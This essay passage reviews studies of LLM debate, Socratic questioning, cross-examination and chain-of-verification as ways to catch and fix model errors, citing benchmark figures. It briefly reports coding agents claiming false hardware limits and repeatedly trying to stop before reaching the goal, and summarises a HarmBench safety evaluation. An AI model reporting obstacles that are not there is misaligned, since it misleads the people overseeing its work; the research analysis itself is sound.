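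The theorem also covers a single model that is repeatedly given its own previous answer. It assumes that a model counts answers as votes, regardless of the reasoning given with them, and that its peers, on average, assign the right answer the same probability as it does.

The experiments fit this fairly well. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy was 72% for a single copy, 77% for a majority vote with no discussion, and 74% for the best form of debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) gives an example of little drift. In a task about how parts of an argument relate to each other, debate changed 249 predictions for the better and 236 for the worse.

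### What the two theorems leave out

Many questioning systems don't satisfy Shin's conditions. In the loop of draft, challenge, answer and revision, the critic reads both the task and the answer, and the generator usually still has access to the task when it revises. The debate prompt that Choi and colleagues used repeats the question in every round. In the price problem, the question contains all the evidence, so no information is lost. Shin accepts that the bound doesn't apply to a protocol that supplies the evidence again in each round.

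A deeper reply is that the data processing inequality limits how much information is present, not how much computation a model has done with it. The starting price and the two percentages fully determine the final price, so in information-theoretic terms the correct answer adds nothing to the question, yet the generator still got it wrong. If asking "What is the price after each step?" leads it to do the multiplication, the answer improves without any new information.

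Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the difficulty to the classical theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They point to AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength using only the rules of its games and no human data. According to the classical theory, it learned almost nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text, which contains as much information as the original, although a person can use it only after decrypting it.

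*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that language models hold information they fail to use. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when shown the text that originally came before it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when answering immediately. When models could write out intermediate reasoning, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

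The form of the question also mattered. A model might correctly answer a question about where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club. The models did worse on such reversed questions, even though they were no worse at picking the right answer from a list. So a critic's question that approaches a fact from another direction could plausibly bring out something the first question missed. If the critic supplies a list of options, though, its question already contains the right answer.

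This reply shows that questioning could help, but not that the questions themselves would cause the improvement. The models in Calderon and colleagues' tests recovered facts by thinking for longer, with no critic present. If extra computation is what matters, questioning has to beat other ways of using the same amount. Debate has not done well by that standard. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models on five tasks, giving debate and majority voting the same number of generated answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points where there was room for improvement, but it tied with voting or lost to it, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens.

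The martingale argument has its own gap, since the reply "120, then 96" is not a vote for any answer to the original problem. A generator might get the price problem right 40% of the time but work out the two steps correctly 95% of the time. Its replies would then support the right answer more often than its first answers did, and acting on them could raise its expected accuracy. A confusing question could just as well produce replies that are worse than the first answer. The theorem doesn't rule out useful questioning, but it does show that questioning helps only if the replies move the generator towards right answers more than towards wrong ones.

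Several papers have added such a pull towards the truth to the same mathematical model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for how each model interprets the arguments it has read, and shows that expected correctness rises if this term favours the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar result when models express more confidence in correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory with different assumptions, under which debate can beat a majority vote. Choi and colleagues themselves tested an idealised version in which a model keeps any correct answer it produces. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary debate. That version needs an answer key, so it shows only how much a reliable pull towards the truth would improve accuracy.

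### When a question brings in something new

When one copy of a model asks another a question that supplies no information, as in one study of coding agents, the question can help only by prompting computation. Other questions lead to information that neither copy had. For example, "What does the till charge?" does this if the generator can look up the transaction, and "What does the contract say about discounts?" does if it can open the contract. Tool calls can help in either way, since a calculator only carries out a computation more reliably, while a search can return a fact that was not in the conversation.

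A critic built on a different model is another possible source of information. Shin argues that mixing models changes how fast information about the evidence disappears but cannot bring it back. This is true of evidence that exists only in the prompt, but a critic that learned the same fact in training doesn't depend on the generator's draft for it. If the critic may only ask questions, its knowledge can reach the generator only through the questions it chooses, which is a form of leakage. Designers who want the best answer will therefore want a different critic than designers who want to test the generator.

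Cho similarly distinguishes two kinds of question. After a correct answer, the agent changes one detail of the student's example and adds nothing else. After a wrong answer, it adds information by describing an everyday case that the student's rule cannot explain.

Shin's main experiment combines questions with fresh access to evidence, in a protocol called Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning. The task is to judge whether scientific claims are correct in the light of published abstracts. The protocol runs roughly as follows:

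1. A model drafts its reasoning about the claim.
2. A questioner asks about a possible weak point in the draft.
3. The system retrieves the five most relevant passages.
4. A checker answers the question from those passages alone, without seeing the claim or the draft, which is a form of isolated answering.
5. The system updates its verdict and either stops or asks another question, up to a maximum of three.

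(The paper's pseudocode differs slightly: the original model answers the questions and the checker verifies its answers.)

Shin scored the reasoning for faithfulness, meaning how far the supplied evidence supports it. The score breaks a response into separate claims, gives each one credit only if some passage implies it, and averages the results. These are the main figures for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 claims:

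| Method | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no debate or questions | 0.349 | 58.8% |
| Socratic questions with evidence supplied again | 0.343 | 48.2% |
| Socratic questions without new evidence | 0.308 | 35.3% |
| Debate (the DebateCV method) | 0.200 | 51.7% |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 0.006 | 53.6% |

Shin emphasises that the protocol recovers 98% of the baseline's faithfulness (0.343 against 0.349), but the baseline is one model answering once. The protocol avoided the damage that debate did, but it did not improve on the single model, and its accuracy was more than ten points lower. Shin says the protocol is not meant to maximise correct answers. Majority voting's score of 0.006 is also less meaningful than it looks, because that method produced only a verdict of about 30 characters, which left almost nothing to score.

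The results are weak evidence that the questions themselves helped. Both Socratic versions asked questions, so the gap between 0.343 and 0.308 is better explained by supplying the evidence again. Even that explanation is uncertain, because Shin elsewhere attributes the same gap to how the prompts framed the task. The Socratic version that was not given the evidence again did worse than the single model on both measures. About 90% of the runs with evidence stopped after one question, so they can hardly have tested all six question types.

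Shin repeated the experiment on 1,000 claims about facts from Wikipedia but, to save money, had the model write its own "evidence" instead of retrieving it. The protocol's advantages over debate and over questioning without evidence did not reappear. This is roughly what we would expect from the data processing argument, since passages the model writes contain no information it did not already have.

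## Cross-examination as a test for false claims

Shin used questions to improve a model's reasoning, whereas cross-examination aims only at detection.

Cross-examination can expose a false claim because the claim may contradict the model's other answers, whereas true answers cannot contradict each other. Suppose a model claims that a novelist was born in 1950, then answers other questions by saying that her first novel came out in 1962 and that she was in her thirties at the time. A judge who has never heard of the novelist can see that at least one of these answers is wrong. As with Socrates' refutations, the judge can't tell which one by logic alone. But if false claims lead to contradictions much more often than true ones do, a contradiction is still evidence against the claim, and experiments can measure how strong that evidence is.

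### Cross-examining GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Cohen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the courtroom. The setup, the follow-up questions and the verdict each have their own prompt. The critic writes its first questions as a batch, and the generator answers them one at a time. After each round of answers, the critic indicates whether it has more questions. In 9–15% of examinations, the critic's verdict was neither "correct" nor "incorrect", which the system treats as a rejection.

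An examination took six or seven questions on average. In two of the three pairings, the critic and the generator were the same model with different prompts. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results when ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least two of the examinations:

| Dataset | False claims | Caught by "Are you sure?" | Caught by cross-examination | Rejected claims that were false |
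|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 19% | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 23% | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| Natural Questions (real users' queries) | 47% | 29% | 76% | 82% |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 54% | 36% | 84% | 87% |

The first of four baselines asked the model "Are you sure?" Most of the claims it rejected were false, but it missed most false claims. The second baseline let the model answer "I don't know", and the third also gave it examples of when to do so. The fourth rejected answers to which the model had assigned a low probability. For GPT-3, it caught 70–86% of false claims, about as many as cross-examination, but only 39–61% of the claims it rejected were false.

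The paper's headline result, over 70% of false claims caught at above 80% precision, is for the best-of-three version, though one of that version's twelve precision figures is 79.3%. When GPT-3 examined itself only once, it caught 65–70% of false claims, with precision between 71% and 82%. The paper also reports that performance drops substantially without follow-up questions, but this comparison is with the best-of-three version. Compared with a single examination, removing the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Most of the apparent benefit of follow-ups therefore came from repeating the examination.

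Cohen and colleagues also prompted the models to give deliberately wrong answers, then cross-examined the models about those answers. ChatGPT rejected 87–99% of its deliberate errors, compared with 76–84% of its unintended ones. We would expect this gap if a model prompted to answer wrongly can often still produce the correct answer, since its other answers would then contradict the wrong one. Tests that use deliberate errors may therefore overstate how well cross-examination detects unintended ones.

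One failure shows why sincere errors are harder to catch. The generator claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the critic asked how many it has, the generator repeated "eight" and added that three edges meet at each. Both statements are true of a cube, so they were consistent with each other. (An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each.) The critic could have asked for the number of faces instead. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, so if the generator had correctly answered that there are eight faces, Euler's formula (vertices − edges + faces = 2) would have given 4 instead of 2. The critic would have needed some geometry to find this contradiction.

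These figures describe language models available in 2023. The errors that models make and their ability to spot contradictions have changed a great deal since then.

### Hiding the draft from the model that answers

In Cohen and colleagues' system, the generator can see its original claim while it answers. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested whether this matters. In their method, one model does everything:

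1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of its answers.

In the paper's example, a model's draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked only where Clinton was born, the model answered Chicago.

The researchers varied what the model could see in step 3. In the "joint" version, it wrote and answered the questions with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, it answered all the questions together without the draft. The "factored" version is isolated answering in a strict form, because each question gets its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers. A final version added a separate comparison of each answer with the draft. The model was Llama 65B, released by Meta in 2023:

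| Version | Precision, easier lists | Precision, harder lists | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint (draft in view) | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored (each question alone) | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

(The biography score is roughly the percentage of stated facts for which an automatic checker found support.)

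Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, but for biographies it added only 2.9 points, while explicitly checking the answers against the draft added another 7.7. The first gain seems to have been small because Llama 65B often produced an answer that contradicted its draft and then failed to act on the contradiction.

The method also removed correct names. In the two-step version, the average number of wrong names on the easier lists fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in correct names relatively small, although it is more than a third.

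Checking worked because single questions were easier than the original task. Only about 17% of the names on the easier lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. On the harder lists, open questions led to higher precision (22%) than yes/no questions (19%), and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained. A question like "Was Clinton born in New York?" reveals the claim to a copy of the model that was supposed to answer without seeing it.

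Later work supports the reason for hiding the draft, though less strongly for the best models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models a wrong draft solution to a problem, told them to check it, and then had them solve the problem themselves. Most open models lost around 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics, and one, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52% to 18% on a set of hard problems. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points on any of the four mathematics sets after reading one wrong draft. The models in this study were solving whole problems, so the effect on short check questions could differ.

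It is less clear how much Chain-of-Verification as a whole helps newer models. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested it on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest average gain was 18.9 points, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the baseline there was 18.6%, worse than guessing among four options, so something other than factual error was probably lowering the models' scores. On school mathematics, the method raised scores by 5.8 points, while simply asking the models to reason step by step raised them by 5.5. On common-sense questions, Chain-of-Verification lowered scores by 1.4 points.

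### Solving each step again

A mathematical solution contains fewer separate facts to check than a biography does, but it does contain steps. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, proposed a method called Socratic Self-Refine that tests the steps individually:

1. The model solves the problem.
2. It splits its solution into sub-questions and sub-answers.
3. It answers each sub-question several more times. It can see the earlier steps but not its old answer to this one.
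4. It scores each old sub-answer by how well it matches the new ones.
5. It picks the least stable step, takes the most common new answer to it, and rewrites the solution.

This is only partly isolated answering. If step 2 of a solution is wrong, every attempt at step 3 starts from that mistake, and the attempts may agree because they share it.

The paper's opening example asks for the distance from the origin to a point (x, y), where x + y = 13 and xy = 24. The draft factorises x² − 13x + 24 as (x − 3)(x − 8). Fresh attempts give (x − 4)(x − 6) and (x − 2)(x − 12), among others, so the method correctly marks the step as unreliable. But all of these factorisations, including the draft's, are wrong, because no two whole numbers multiply to 24 and add up to 13. The sub-question has a false presupposition, and a majority vote among the attempts shown could not fix it. The problem doesn't need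 the factorisation, because x² + y² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, which gives a distance of 11.

The gains were still substantial for a small model. On the 2025 problems of a US mathematics competition, GPT-5-mini scored 37% unaided, 54% with ordinary self-review and revision, and 62% with the fullest version of Socratic Self-Refine. This version checks the overall plan first and re-solves steps only when the ordinary review finds nothing wrong.

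The full GPT-5 improved much less. On 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, its accuracy rose from 28.0% to 29.6%, a gain of about 15 questions. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points on questions with numerical answers and fell by 2.3 points on the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step checking helps less with abstract problems.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since every step needs several new answers in every round. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), the fair comparison for such methods is a majority vote among independent attempts that use the same amount of compute. Shi and colleagues did run a comparison at similar compute, for GPT-5-mini on the 2025 competition problems, and their method did better. That is encouraging, but it covers one model on one small set of problems.

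Shi and colleagues also used the step scores solely to detect wrong solutions. Asking the model to grade the solution generally separated right solutions from wrong ones better than the scores did. The scores caught more of the wrong solutions, especially in logic puzzles, but also flagged more right ones as wrong. This may explain why the method works best as a second check on solutions that have already passed an ordinary review.

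### From contradiction to falsity

All three methods rely on roughly the same argument:

1. If a claim is false, the generator will usually say other things that conflict with it.
2. If a claim is true, the generator's other answers will usually agree with it.
3. The critic will ask the questions that bring out a conflict and will recognise it.
4. So a contradiction is evidence that the claim is false, and an examination without one is evidence that it is true.

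To see how strong this evidence could be, suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims, 300 of them false, and the critic finds contradictions in 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. These rates are close to ChatGPT's in 2023, when it caught 76–84% of its false claims and wrongly rejected about 3–15% of its true ones, a range calculated from the published figures.

The critic then finds contradictions in 240 false claims and 70 true ones, so a claim that produces a contradiction has a 77% chance of being false (240/310). Of the 690 claims that pass, 60 (9%) are false. Both a contradiction and a pass are therefore evidence about whether a claim is true, provided that the three premises hold about as well as these rates assume.

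**Some errors are consistent.** The first premise has some support. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) reports that when a conversation starts from an invented answer, the model tends to waver and reverse itself in later turns. But *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors from guessing, which vary with the question's wording, from misconceptions learned in training, which tend to recur however the question is worded.

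In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated how common stubborn hallucinations are in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and tried about ten rewordings, along with different instructions and sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer in 62% of cases, while the model stayed confidently wrong throughout in 36%.

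Neither figure translates directly into a detection rate. A model that is always wrong may still give different wrong answers, which a critic could notice. But an error that at least one rewording corrects may remain under most others. In the median case, only 13–17% of rewordings produced the right answer, so a critic that asks two or three questions could easily miss the error.

Allowing the models to answer "I don't know" cut the confidently wrong group from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models now expressed uncertainty. This change is easy to make, so a designer should probably try it before building a cross-examination. Detectors that rely on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors on average.

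Other estimates vary with the errors studied. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave an identical answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of a class of particularly confident errors in small models persisted across ten runs. Among answers to which the models gave at least 95% probability, agreement between runs was almost useless for telling right from wrong, with AUROC scores of 0.535 and 0.516. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, and guessing scores 0.5.

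Consistent errors also limit the value of repeating an examination. In the example, 60 false claims passed. If the critic missed them by chance, a second examination at the same rate would catch 48 of them. If they are consistent errors, it would catch none and would wrongly reject about 63 more true claims, so the share of false claims among those that pass would rise from 8.7% to 9.6%.

**A generator can contradict its own correct answer by getting a check question wrong.** When Cohen and colleagues read a sample of examinations, they found wrong answers to the critic's questions in 45% of the cases where the critic had rejected a correct claim. A contradiction can also be mostly a matter of wording. In their example about the Greek god of marriage, the generator named Hymenaeus but also confirmed that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the case against the original claim rests largely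 on the difference between "god" and "goddess".

If contradictions appeared in 30% of true claims instead of 10%, a claim with a contradiction would be only 53% likely to be false. Contradictions are also weaker evidence when the generator is more accurate. Suppose only 5% of its claims are false and the critic's rates stay at 80% and 10%. Among 1,000 claims, the critic finds contradictions in 40 false ones and 95 true ones, so about 70% of the claims it flags are true. A designer who applies a method from 2023 to a much more accurate model should therefore expect contradictions to be weaker evidence of falsity, unless the new model also contradicts its true claims less often.

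**The critic may have the same blind spots as the model it questions.** This threatens the third premise. The closest tests on recent models use checking and written review rather than questioning, but the problem is much the same. *PROVE* (2026) had several models check answers to questions about medical images. Checks by a different model had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.726 when a model checked its own answers. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models scored about 0.64 to 0.65 on theirs.

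Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Starting a fresh session, without the conversation in which the work was written, did not significantly change how well Claude reviewed it. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

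Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

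Suppose that shared errors reduce the critic's detection rate in the original example from 80% to 30%. The critic now finds contradictions in only 90 of the 300 false claims. Of the 840 claims that pass, 210 (25%) are false. Before any questioning, 30% of the claims were false, so the judge learns very little from the fact that a claim passed. The transcript could look as reassuring as one from a good critic, with as many sensible questions and consistent answers.

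Designers have some control over this, because some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on GPQA's hardest questions. In cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, the rate at which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the pairs. A low rate is not enough, since a weak critic could also disagree with the generator by making its own mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely an answer is according to a second model, and lists as a limitation that the second model must be the better guide to what is correct.

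## Whether questions improve the answer

Repairing an answer is harder to study than detecting an error in it, because an answer may improve after questioning for reasons that have little to do with the questions. The generator might have improved the answer on a second attempt without them, or the critic may have revealed the correction.

### What a fair test would compare

Suppose a generator solves 60 out of 100 problems like the one about the shop's prices, and solves 70 after a critic has questioned it. To find out what the questions contributed, an experimenter could save all 100 original answers and then try four treatments on them:

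- another attempt, with no critic
- a contentless challenge, such as "Are you sure?"
- a stated critique
- questions from the same critic model, with the same view of the task

If another attempt without questions or a critique raises the score to 69, the questions account for one extra solved problem. If stating the critique directly raises the score to 75, it works better than asking questions.

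An experiment that compares a critic that asks questions with one that makes statements has to use the same model for both, since otherwise a difference in results could come from a difference in ability. That model can be a copy of the generator, to test what questioning can do without outside knowledge, or a stronger model, to test whether an expert should ask or tell.

The treatments should also use similar amounts of compute. Researchers usually measure this in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In the treatment with no critic, the model should use its budget to make as many further attempts as it can, followed by a vote on the answer.

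Answer leakage needs a separate check, for example showing the task and the question to a model too weak to solve the task alone. If that model gives the right answer, the question probably contained much of the solution. "Isn't 1.2 × 0.8 equal to 0.96, so that the price falls by 4%?" would fail this check. The check isn't perfect, because a good question can also help a weak model work out the answer itself. The critic should also question right answers, because if it questioned only wrong ones, any question would reveal a mistake.

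None of the four studies below meets this whole standard, and only one comes close to comparing asking with stating.

### Fewer unsafe responses, with a different model asking

Asad and colleagues tested questioning on HarmBench, a set of direct requests for harmful material. In their system, three small models answer each request, read one another's answers and answer again, for three rounds in all. One version adds a Socratic questioner, which reads the answers after each of the first two rounds and asks a question. In another version, a single model answers while a "devil" always disputes what it wrote and an "angel" always supports it. A safety classifier then labels every answer safe or unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe answers for two different sets of three models:

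| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision with no outside input | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Peer discussion | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| "Devil" and "angel" | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Peer discussion with a Socratic questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The percentages for the questioner understate its effect because they cover all three rounds, including the first, in which the models answered before anyone had questioned them. If those first answers were equally safe with and without a questioner, its advantage over peer discussion in the two rounds it could influence was 11.7 points in the first set, rather than 7.8, and 8.7 points in the second, rather than 5.8.

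Peer discussion is the most useful baseline here because it already lets the models see other answers and try again. The questioner added only about a tenth more tokens, so extra compute is unlikely to explain the gap.

Repeated sampling does not explain the improvement either. For the second set of models, Asad and colleagues drew five independent answers per model, which used more tokens than the questioned discussion. On average, 42.7% of those answers were unsafe. Even when a request counted as handled safely if any of the five answers was safe, the failure rate was 29.7%, slightly worse than the 28.9% with questioning. This scoring favors sampling, because in practice something would have to pick out the safe answer.

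So the questioner made a difference, but it is much less clear that its questions were the reason. The questioner was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that took no part in answering, and Asad and colleagues chose it partly for its "strong safety performance". It was instructed to look for ethical concerns and unintended consequences, and one of its sample questions was whether bad actors could misuse the answer. The answering models were instructed to give thorough and persuasive answers, with no mention of safety. The questioner therefore introduced a consideration that the conversation might otherwise have lacked. A one-line reminder to think about misuse might have had much the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

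The questioner also criticized answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking questions. In a transcript that the paper presents as a typical example, the questioner first points out that one of the answers still contains specific harmful details and that this raises concerns, then asks the model that gave that answer a question.

Asad and colleagues recognised the problem with using a stronger questioner and replaced GPT-4o-mini with a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters, smaller than any of the three models it questioned. Between the first and third rounds, the share of unsafe answers fell from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. For the third model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, it fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. The researchers conclude that the gains do not depend on a strong questioner.

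I don't think this follows from a fall between rounds, because answers also become safer between rounds when nobody asks questions.

In a separate test of peer discussion without a questioner, Asad and colleagues found that Grok-4's unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% over three rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.0% to 1.3%. The overall rates in the table allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over three rounds and three models, discussions with the weaker questioner produced about 35% unsafe answers, roughly the same as peer discussion with no questioner (34.7%) and well above the rate with GPT-4o-mini as questioner (28.9%). The comparison is rough, because the DeepSeek model's first answers were unusually unsafe in the run with the weaker questioner, but it suggests that much of the benefit depended on which model asked the questions.

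The benefit was also smaller in a third set of models, where adding GPT-4o-mini's questions reduced unsafe answers from 22.9% to 20.7%. One of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, refused almost every request from the start, so it had little room to improve. The other two improved by 2.4 and 3.9 points.

The paper's nearest equivalent to a critic that states its criticisms is self-critique, in which a model criticises its own answer against a rule written by people and then revises it. On HarmBench, which uses direct requests, self-critique did better than questioning, with 15.4% unsafe answers in the first set of models and 8.3% in the second. On CoSafe, a set of conversations that approach harmful subjects less directly, it did worse, with 8.1% and 11.2% unsafe answers, against 4.5% and 5.8% with questions. The researchers' claim to outperform self-critique is about versions of their system that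 also remember past mistakes. The written rules gave self-critique information that the questioner did not have, so these results don't settle whether asking or stating works better.

The models may have become safer by becoming less useful. A refusal counts as a safe answer, and it is the right one for most HarmBench requests, but a questioned model might also refuse harmless requests. Asad and colleagues tested models on trivia questions and on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and mostly found little change. They ran those tests on models with the added memory, so the effect of the questioner alone is unknown.

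A model can also give a safer answer by changing the subject. In the same transcript, the critic asks about the ethics of sharing such details, and the model's next answer is about ethics. This is a good outcome when the original request was harmful, but on an ordinary task, a model that answers the critic's question instead of the user's has failed.

### A coding agent steered by questions

Speed is easier to measure than safety. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. They compared the results with FlashAttention-3, an expert-written kernel for the operation a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others.

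The first agent worked without human guidance. Software summarised its speed measurements, retrieved documentation and stored lessons from earlier steps, and a script picked what to try next from sixteen optimisations. After 133 steps it had stalled at 0.50 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, averaged over 26 configurations (the paper's comparison table gives 0.48), and it did not match FlashAttention-3 in any of them. The second agent had ordinary programming tools, a program that checked and timed each attempt, and a person who sent it short messages. It reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and matched or beat it in 22 of the 26 configurations.

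Oliaro and colleagues then looked through the logs for what the questions before the largest gains had in common. They list six properties:

- The question contains no answer.
- The agent can answer it by measuring something with the tools it has.
- It moves the agent to a different layer of the system, such as from the kernel to the code that launches it.
- It challenges a claimed limit, by asking whether the limit belongs to the hardware or to the agent's own design.
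- It is short.
- It makes the agent justify the structure it started with.

Timing mattered too. The person mostly left the agent alone, and it made about 71 tool calls for every human message. The times to ask a question were at the start of a project, when progress plateaued, when the agent claimed to have finished or reached a limit, when an improvement was suspiciously large, and when the agent had explained away a failure.

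One question was which configurations were pulling the average down. The agent had been tuning a part of the kernel that it considered the priority. It then made a table of all the configurations and found several running on a slow fallback at about 1% of the reference speed. Fixing this raised the average from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. Later, the agent described its result as a "genuine ceiling". Another question led it to measure the code around the kernel, and it found a small delay in every call. Removing the delay raised the average from 1.02 to 1.13.

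The researchers turned the recurring questions into a question bank. The first version had 48 questions, but 21 named the reference kernel and 13 named features of this particular operation, so those would have been little use elsewhere. The released version has 101 core questions, grouped by where the lost time might be. Each question must be answerable by a measurement and must not name a technique to apply. Of the 101 questions, 29 came at least partly from the logs. The other 72 came from public accounts of how engineers optimised similar programs, and the agent has not yet used them.

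The agent can also ask itself such questions. Its standing instructions include a list of them and a procedure: measure the starting program, decide which layer each delay comes from before editing any code, estimate how fast that part could be, form a hypothesis, and only then rewrite. It can send copies of itself to investigate different hypotheses, and each copy must return a hypothesis and a way to test it rather than a finished change. One model is then both generator and questioning critic. Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this works as well without a person.

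The difference between 0.50 and 1.13 is large, but the two agents differed in many ways besides questions. Most obviously, a person steered only one of them. Across all the sessions behind the project, that person sent 162 messages, of which 58 (36%) were directives and 44 (27%) were questions. The rest were approvals, corrections and goals. Counted by phrasing alone, 63 of the messages (39%) were questions, including 12 of the 19 corrections. In the head-to-head comparison, 17 of the 40 messages were questions, so the agent also had a good deal of help from the other 23 messages, which came from a knowledgeable person.

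The second agent also had a head start, because it had spent the previous two days building a kernel for a related set of tests. A separate rule sent it back to work whenever it tried to stop before meeting the goal, which happened 59 times across the sessions where the rule was active. The first agent's tools may have held it back. Its memory recorded a supposed hardware limit that FlashAttention-3 does not run into, and each new session inherited that conclusion without the reasoning. Oliaro and colleagues call this memory "actively harmful". Perhaps an agent with no such memory and no questions would have done nearly as well as the one they steered. Each agent ran only once, so we cannot tell how much of the gap was luck.

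The claim that questions caused the largest gains comes from reading the logs afterwards. One of the researchers labelled the messages, already knowing which ones had preceded a breakthrough. Working back from the breakthroughs also leaves out the questions that led nowhere. The before-and-after comparisons are still suggestive, particularly where the agent said it had reached a limit and then got past it within hours. In a later project, an automated search stalled at 0.78 times the reference speed, and a question about where the time was going led to the last 22 percentage points of improvement. But an instruction to "measure the whole call, not just the kernel" might have worked just as well.

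Oliaro and colleagues say that none of the large gains followed a message that gave the agent information it lacked. This is true only in a narrow sense. The person used expertise to decide which measurement to ask for, and that choice itself conveyed information, as did the informed critic's choice of question about an eight-step proof. In one question, the person also stated a critique outright, asking why the agent thought it had met the goal and adding, "We are still well below parity."

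The researchers have designed a better experiment but not run it. It would give the same model and budget to four agents: the tool-rich agent, a bare agent, a bare agent with automatic questions from the bank, and a bare agent with a human questioner. This would show whether asking questions works better than not asking them, and whether the bank can replace the person. A fifth agent, given the same hints as instructions, would show whether phrasing them as questions matters.

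### Asking compared with checking directly

*CuriousTogether* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that last point. It had copies of the same model discuss a task, with or without instructions to be curious and ask each other questions, using six small open models and eight tasks. The copies share the same knowledge, so none of them is a better-informed coach.

Curious groups did better on seven of the eight tasks, but only three of those gains remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight tasks at once: generating scientific hypotheses, a word-association game, and avoiding gender stereotypes when assigning jobs to people. The gain on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, is doubtful. The paper reports a gain of 0.42 points in one place, but elsewhere it gives scores of 48.97 with curiosity and 49.39 without, a loss of the same size.

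The effects were small on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.8% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and fell from 70.3% to 69.6% on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of factual reasoning. The researchers noticed that on StrategyQA a question sometimes started a new line of discussion that the problem did not need.

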